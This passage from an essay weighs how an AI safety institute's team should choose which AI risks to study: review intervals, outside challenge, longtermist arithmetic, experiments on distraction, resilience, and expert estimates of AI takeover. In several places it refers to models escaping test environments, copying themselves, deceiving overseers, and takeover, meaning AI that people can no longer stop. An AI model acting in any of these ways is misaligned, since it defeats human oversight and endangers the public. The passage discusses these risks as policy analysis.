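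Reviews cost money too. Suppose each one takes £4,000 of staff time, a rejected risk has a 20% chance each year of becoming worth studying, and every month that the team fails to notice costs the public £30,000. If the team reviews the risk every *T* months, it will notice the change *T*/2 months late on average. The yearly cost is then £48,000 ÷ *T* for reviews and £3,000 × *T* for delay:

| Time between reviews | Cost of reviews | Expected cost of delay | Total per year |
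|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | £48,000 | £3,000 | £51,000 |
| 4 months | £12,000 | £12,000 | £24,000 |
| 12 months | £4,000 | £36,000 | £40,000 |

Four months is the best interval here. If delay were four times as harmful, the best interval would be two months. Few teams could estimate these figures well, but even rough estimates would show that a fast-moving risk and a slow one shouldn't both be reviewed annually.

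A new frontier model, a serious incident, a change in the law or a result from another laboratory may suddenly undermine the reason for rejecting a risk, and the team shouldn't wait for the next scheduled review to reconsider it. After the attack on Hugging Face, any team that had rejected loss of control because models couldn't escape from a test environment would have needed to meet within days.

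OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that a company can fail to make a promised revision after the trigger for it occurs. OpenAI was busy that summer strengthening its safeguards, which was arguably more urgent than rewriting a document, but a team will usually be busy when a trigger occurs. One remedy is to decide in advance what happens if nobody acts, for example that a rejected risk the team hasn't reviewed within thirty days of a trigger returns to the list with a small budget until someone gives a written reason to remove it.

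A team that already reserves money for severe risks that fail a gate could fund that budget by holding back part of the reserve for events during the year. With a reserve of £200,000, it might commit £120,000 in January and keep £80,000 for these events. If none has happened by October, it can spend the £80,000 on building a measure for whichever rejected risk worries it most.

### Finding what nobody listed

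A list of risks covers only those that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's first framework had a separate category for "unknown unknowns", which OpenAI later removed. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected to the removal because revising a framework after a risk becomes known does not replace preparing before anyone has identified it.

Preparing for unidentified risks is hard, but a team could use some of the reserve to pay testers who have no assigned risk category and report whatever surprises them. OpenAI learned about the failures of its long-running model in a similar way, by letting a limited number of staff use it and watching what happened. A research body without early access to models could collect odd cases from hospitals, schools and banks, and check each quarter which of them fit no entry on its list.

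### Letting outsiders challenge the list

People who chose a list have reasons to defend it, and few companies have anyone whose job is to challenge it. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. These scores measure written commitments, so some companies may do more than their scores suggest.

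In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors may find that OpenAI handles a listed risk badly, but the announcement does not describe assessing whether the list itself is right as part of their work.

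A research team could give its register to a few outsiders and ask each to write the strongest case for putting one excluded risk back on it. The team would have to accept the case or publish a reply. Radsch's objection about children and authoritarian states is a reason to invite people who know the groups most exposed to a harm, since a panel made up only of AI researchers may overlook the same harms as the team.

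The team can also benefit from asking some outsiders to judge the risks before they see its decisions. Suppose the team has rejected twenty risks, and an outside panel with the same evidence would reject sixteen of them. The team can then spend most of the review on the other four. Agreement on the sixteen makes it less likely that the choice depended on who happened to be on the team, though both groups could still be wrong.

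Frequent reviews could make long studies impossible. A two-year trial of AI companion users is of little use if the team abandons it after six months because another risk has become more urgent. Reviewers should use each review mainly to decide where new money goes, and stop a project only if its results could no longer affect any decision. They should also be able to remove risks from the list, because otherwise every new entry leaves fewer resources for the rest.

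## Is it right to favour near-term risks that can be tracked and mitigated?

A team can review its list on time, record every rejection and invite outside critics, and still spend its money badly if the tests themselves favour the wrong risks. AISI published little in their defence. It wrote that the greatest risks of new technologies "rarely come from the technology itself" but from how people deploy and adopt it. That explains why it has a team for societal risks, but not why the team should prefer the ones it can track. The best case for the tests probably runs like this:

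1. A research body can't study every risk.
2. Its research matters because of the harm it prevents.
3. Research prevents more harm when people can observe the risk and do something to reduce it.
4. So the body should give priority to risks that it can track and that someone can mitigate.

This argument doesn't favour near-term risks, but there are other reasons to favour them. A team that studies these risks gets feedback on its work, the public can check what the team achieved, and the team's skills may carry over to later risks.

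### Testing the premises

The first premise is true, but a government can't use the limit on one team's budget to decide how to divide its money between that team and another that studies loss of control.

The second needs an addition to cover research that shows a feared harm isn't real, which prevents no harm but avoids an unnecessary remedy. It also leaves open whose harm counts, and when. Someone who counts only harm in the next five years and someone who counts harm over the next thousand can both accept it and choose quite different risks.

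The third premise is true only when comparing risks of similar severity. In the worked example, loss of control rated poorly for tracking and mitigation but could still come first because its harm was so much greater. The premise therefore supports favouring risks that can be tracked and mitigated, but not excluding every risk that scores badly on these criteria.

A better argument for favouring near-term risks is that researchers can learn from feedback. If a team designs a warning for bank customers, it can find out within months whether losses fell, and drop the warning if they didn't. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from the failure. But Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", people have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them in advance. The lack of feedback makes research on extinction less reliable,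 but it also means that the research shouldn't be postponed. Rehearsals can partly make up for the missing feedback. AISI's simulated networks, for example, gave it feedback on attacks that nobody had yet carried out on a real network.

Public accountability also favours near-term work, though less than it first appears. If a team promises to cut invoice scams by a tenth, a parliamentary committee can ask two years later whether it did. A team working on loss of control could report only that no catastrophe had happened, which would probably have been true without the team's work. But even for fraud, nobody can say how much of the loss is due to AI, so the committee would struggle to give the team credit or blame. Judging a team by its figures may also push it towards projects whose success is easy to show.

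*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from today's AI can magnify other existential risks, on top of the damage they already do. The paper is a self-described first step and leaves later work to estimate how likely such effects are.

The other part of the argument is that skills carry over, but only some do. A team that learns to investigate AI incidents at banks could use the same methods after an AI agent escapes from a laboratory, but knowing how romance scammers choose their victims won't help the team notice a model that deceives its overseers. A team that relies on this argument should name the later risk and the skill that would help with it.

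### The longtermist objection

Longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future. For them, the end of humanity would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically damage its potential.

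His 2002 paper gave two further reasons to treat such risks separately. First, people's instincts and institutions developed in response to disasters that humanity survived, so they may respond too weakly to one that humanity would not survive. Second, protection from extinction is a global public good. A country that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, so countries will probably provide too little. The second reason is in effect an argument from neglectedness, which AISI's tests leave out.

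Bostrom later argued that a utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing and is neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes this and argues against it from within longtermism, so even some longtermists think other priorities can compete with reducing existential risk.

Bostrom's view rests on simple arithmetic. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, there will be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million would then save 100 million lives on average. A team that believed this would hardly care whether it could track the risk.

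*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that such calculations greatly inflate the benefit. One mistake is to treat extinction risk over the whole billion years as a single risk. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an extinction risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, so the apparently tiny improvement would require cutting the risk about a hundred thousandfold and keeping it that low.

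Another mistake is to ignore the other dangers. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect about four more centuries if it survives this one. In Bostrom's example, those four centuries contain 4 billion lives, so reducing this century's risk by one in a hundred million saves 40 future lives on average instead of 100 million. Thorstad also notes that the population may shrink. He applied the first two corrections to published estimates for a $250 billion programme against biological risks. On the most favourable model, the cost of saving a year of life rose from at most $5 to at least $250. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

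The numbers become huge again if the risk falls to a very low level after a dangerous period, as Toby Ord thinks it could. But the objection to AISI's tests doesn't depend on them. About eight billion people are alive now, so reducing the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point would save up to 80 million of them on average. So someone who cares only about people alive today can still think that a risk's extreme severity outweighs the difficulty of tracking it.

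### Soon, sudden and sharp

Ord agrees with more of AISI's approach than one might expect. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and argued that reducing it should be a major global priority. He advised prioritising those existential risks that are soon, sudden and sharp.

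Ord's reasons for favouring risks that strike soon would suit AISI well. People can deal with later risks when they are closer, probably with more resources. It is also clearer what to do about a danger that is close, so early work on a distant one is more likely to be misdirected. These reasons don't depend on any view about the far future. But they fail when preparation takes a long time, or when the chance to measure something will disappear, as it may with doctors' diagnostic skills.

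The public and policymakers have little time to react to a sudden risk. If risks were prioritised by how suddenly they arrive, a market crash should come ahead of emotional dependence, but AISI's tests do not rank either risk above the other.

Ord's and AISI's criteria conflict over sharp risks, which are unlikely to be preceded by smaller disasters that serve as warnings. Ord would give these risks higher priority, because warnings prompt other people to act and a risk without them will get too little attention. AISI's trackability test would give them lower priority, because the team might not see them coming. A city choosing whether to prepare for floods or an earthquake faces a similar problem. If the river rises every spring, the council already worries about floods, so an extra engineer would probably do more good working on earthquakes. But someone whose job is to read river gauges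 is more useful working on floods. Similarly, a team that monitors AI risks should favour those that give warnings, while a team that works on prevention has reason to favour sharp risks.

The conflict is also smaller than it first appears, because capability tests can provide a warning before any harm occurs. For example, a laboratory test can show that a model is able to copy itself before any model has done so in the outside world. A sharp risk can therefore be trackable even if counting past harms would reveal nothing.

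Like AISI, Ord does not say how to combine the criteria. *A Critique of The Precipice*, written for a criticism contest, gives an example of two people whose disagreement his advice does not settle. One puts AI first because it is the most likely cause of catastrophe and is sharp. The other puts nuclear war first because it may come sooner and would leave survivors more vulnerable to other risks.

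Another objection in the same critique is that Ord hardly estimates tractability. Where nobody knows which risks are more tractable, he would divide resources in proportion to each one's share of the total risk. But according to the critique, people do know something about tractability. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas nobody has a precise account of how advanced AI would go wrong. A team that uses AISI's tests at least has to consider what anyone could do about a risk.

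### Small probabilities and missing evidence

A common reply to Bostrom is that his reasoning would justify almost anything. If a tiny probability matters whenever the possible harm is large enough, a team would have to work on whichever disaster someone described as the worst. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

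In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) thinks this objection is reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. For a threat to the whole species, he suggests a very crude upper limit on that probability, based on the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights.

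It would be hard to show that the risk from AI is that low. But the principle is only a guide to which risks a team shouldn't dismiss, and doesn't rank them. A one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, and plenty of ordinary risks have a higher average toll.

Another reply is that a public body shouldn't act without evidence. Price answers with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned the day before that it was too cold to launch, though they had no large statistical trials to cite. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at NASA put the actual risk at about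 one in 100.

Price acknowledges the comparison is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while AI experts who warn of extinction are mostly thinking of systems nobody has built. Other experts also disagree with them. But Price argues the two sides don't bear the same burden of proof. A research body is more like an emergency department, which accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, than a criminal court, which accepts that some guilty people go free. If a research body acts on a false alarm, it loses only the time and money spent on one study.

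Thorstad lists other ways to resist the longtermist case, such as refusing to gamble on low or ambiguous probabilities, or holding that duties to people alive now come first. He doubts that these would be enough if preventing extinction were thousands of times more cost-effective than the alternatives, so he questions the arithmetic instead.

*A Critique of The Precipice* found no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. This lack of evidence is a good reason to limit the planning period and not plan for 2060, but it doesn't justify ignoring an extreme risk that could arrive in 2028.

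### People whom AI already harms

Other critics think AISI looks too far ahead. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and says the main concern should be preventing massive suffering from "existing and soon-to-exist technologies". It argues that researchers can reduce even the existential risk by working on tangible, pressing problems.

This sounds close to AISI's "current and near-term", but AISI also requires frontier AI. Suppose a council uses a ten-year-old scoring program to decide which benefit claims to investigate, and wrongly stops payments to 2,000 families. The harm has already happened, and the council can count the victims and switch the program off. But the case fails the enablement test because no frontier model was involved.

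AISI could reply that it specialises in frontier AI and that others can study ordinary software. That is fair if they do, but several bodies may specialise in the same way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, to risks that arise at the frontier. They dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, and said the report would complement broader assessments such as one by a United Nations panel. AISI provides part of the report's secretariat.

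Calling something a "risk" can also obscure the harm it has already done. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* that a risk for one community may be a harm that another is already experiencing. They advised the UK government to learn from people AI had directly harmed, as well as from technical experts.

Some critics go further and claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this claim into two steps: such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it may have caused the talk of extinction too. Investment also doesn't have to distract anyone, since companies worry a good deal about immediate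 harms that could damage their brands. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi then asked what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The threatening headlines changed the average ratings like this:

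| What people rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Whether AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| How much immediate harms would matter (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| How likely immediate harms are (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

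The significance tests account for the number of hypotheses tested. Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction from other harms, and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. Reading about extinction made people take extinction more seriously but had no consistent effect on their concern about other harms.

That is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but reading five headlines is not like reading the news for three years. The participants could also give every harm a high rating, whereas a research body that spends £1 million on one risk can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes told the University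 of Zurich only that long-term discussion doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A study of how research funders divided their grants before and after 2023 would be more relevant to AISI's choice.

### Resilience instead of prediction

A research body might avoid much of this dispute by working on measures that help whichever forecast is right. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society as earlier technologies did. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides on the work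 with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades and says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

The best defence of a team like AISI's is probably that some mitigations work whatever causes the failure. For example, a power company that can run its network by hand doesn't need to know whether its AI is most likely to fail by accident, under attack or by ignoring instructions. *A Critique of The Precipice* reaches a similar conclusion, even though it accepts that existential risks matter most. Because nobody can forecast unprecedented disasters well, it recommends making food, water, medicine and energy supplies more robust before working on specific risks.

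The approach has two weaknesses. First, resilience means recovering from a disaster, so it helps little if nobody survives or if people permanently lose the power to change course. The critique also admits that planning for humanity's recovery means treating some deaths as acceptable losses. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on slow change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that effects may be gradual only at first, though its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. The rapid gains in capability during 2026 fit that reply better than the assumption of slow change, but they are weaker evidence about how fast people will adopt the technology.

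The argument also gives no reason to neglect ordinary harms. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell points out that the argument doesn't apply to laws against the harms of today's generative AI, such as deepfakes and job losses.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

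A strict trackability test makes the second mistake more likely, because a team that requires good data before it starts will often start late. But the dilemma is much milder for research than for law, because a team that finds no danger loses only some time, while a law is hard to undo. A research body can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than a legislature can, and its results give the legislature better evidence.

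Some policies are easier to reverse than others. A government could require firms to label trades by AI agents, under a rule that would expire after two years unless Parliament renewed it. If the rule produced nothing useful, little would be lost. By contrast, Janjeva and colleagues warned in 2023 that delay could do damage even without a disaster, because widespread fear might stop people from adopting useful AI.

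### When the extreme risk is also near-term

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models from human feedback, thinks the worst risks are not far away, as much of the dispute assumes they are. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His estimate for the coming year was about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

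If Christiano is even roughly right, we can put this risk first without counting future generations. If a takeover has only a one in ten chance of killing a tenth of humanity, a 10% chance of a takeover next year means 8 million expected deaths. Even if Christiano's figure is a hundred times too high, that leaves 80,000 expected deaths, far more than the number in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

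The risk would also pass the near-term test and meet Ord's "soon" criterion, and it might not be sharp. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that Christiano, discussing the attack on Hugging Face, said people had already seen "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before a disaster. If so, there have already been warnings, and the trackability test is no reason to exclude the risk.

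The remaining disagreement is about facts. Christiano's figures are one expert's judgement, and Narayanan, another expert, expects decades of gradual change. A team doesn't have to decide which of them is right before it acts. It could ask both what they expect to see by next June, and then check. Christiano wrote in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This is awkward for OpenAI, although critics sometimes suspect that such warnings serve the industry.

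A study that takes two and a half years to affect policy would take up most of Christiano's three years. According to Constantin, the remedy he proposed was for AI companies to stop their work on better algorithms "right now". If he is right, governments need to decide about a slowdown more than they need another research programme. Useful research would then be work that produces results within months, such as testing whether a company can contain its own models or agreeing on what evidence should trigger a halt.

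The societal team's list is reasonable only if the government as a whole spends enough on the risks it leaves out. People who study scams don't all need to switch to those risks, because a specialist in bank fraud may have little to offer on the control of AI models, and AISI has other teams for that.

### Who should decide

Experts disagree about which AI risks are most important, which makes it harder to leave the choice to them. Janjeva and colleagues contrast AI with climate science, where most experts agree on the most important risks even if they differ about what to do. They warn that without such agreement, those with the loudest voices, often in industry, will shape policy around their own interests.

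Experts and the public also seem to have different priorities. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, members of the public were most concerned about bias and other ethical problems, misinformation, and job losses. Of these, only misinformation was among the five risks rated most severe in Saeri and colleagues' survey of experts.

The two groups differ partly because they answered different questions. The experts rated how bad the outcomes could be, while the public showed its preference for immediate risks by rating them as more likely. The public rated existential and immediate risks about equally on how much the harm would matter if it happened. So the two groups may disagree less about values than their priorities suggest. The experiments also date from 2024, and people may have changed their minds since the incidents of 2026.

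Some of the choices are not for experts to make. An expert can estimate how many people a market crash would ruin, but has no special authority on whether ruining a pensioner is worse than ruining a shareholder, or on how much people born in 2100 should count. Experts who design a rating scale may answer such questions without meaning to. Saeri and colleagues used a severity scale with no column for harm to animals or AI systems, but still asked experts to rate risks to AI welfare. Several replied that their scores reflected uncertainty about the question more than a view of the risk.

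Elected politicians have a better claim to make these choices, although they have their own reasons to prefer results before the next election. Ministers could set the share of the budget for severe risks with poor evidence and publish their reasons, while researchers choose the projects. A panel of ordinary citizens, including some whom AI has already harmed, could propose its own share first. If the panel proposed 10% and the experts 50%, both groups could say whether they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is or about how much it would matter.
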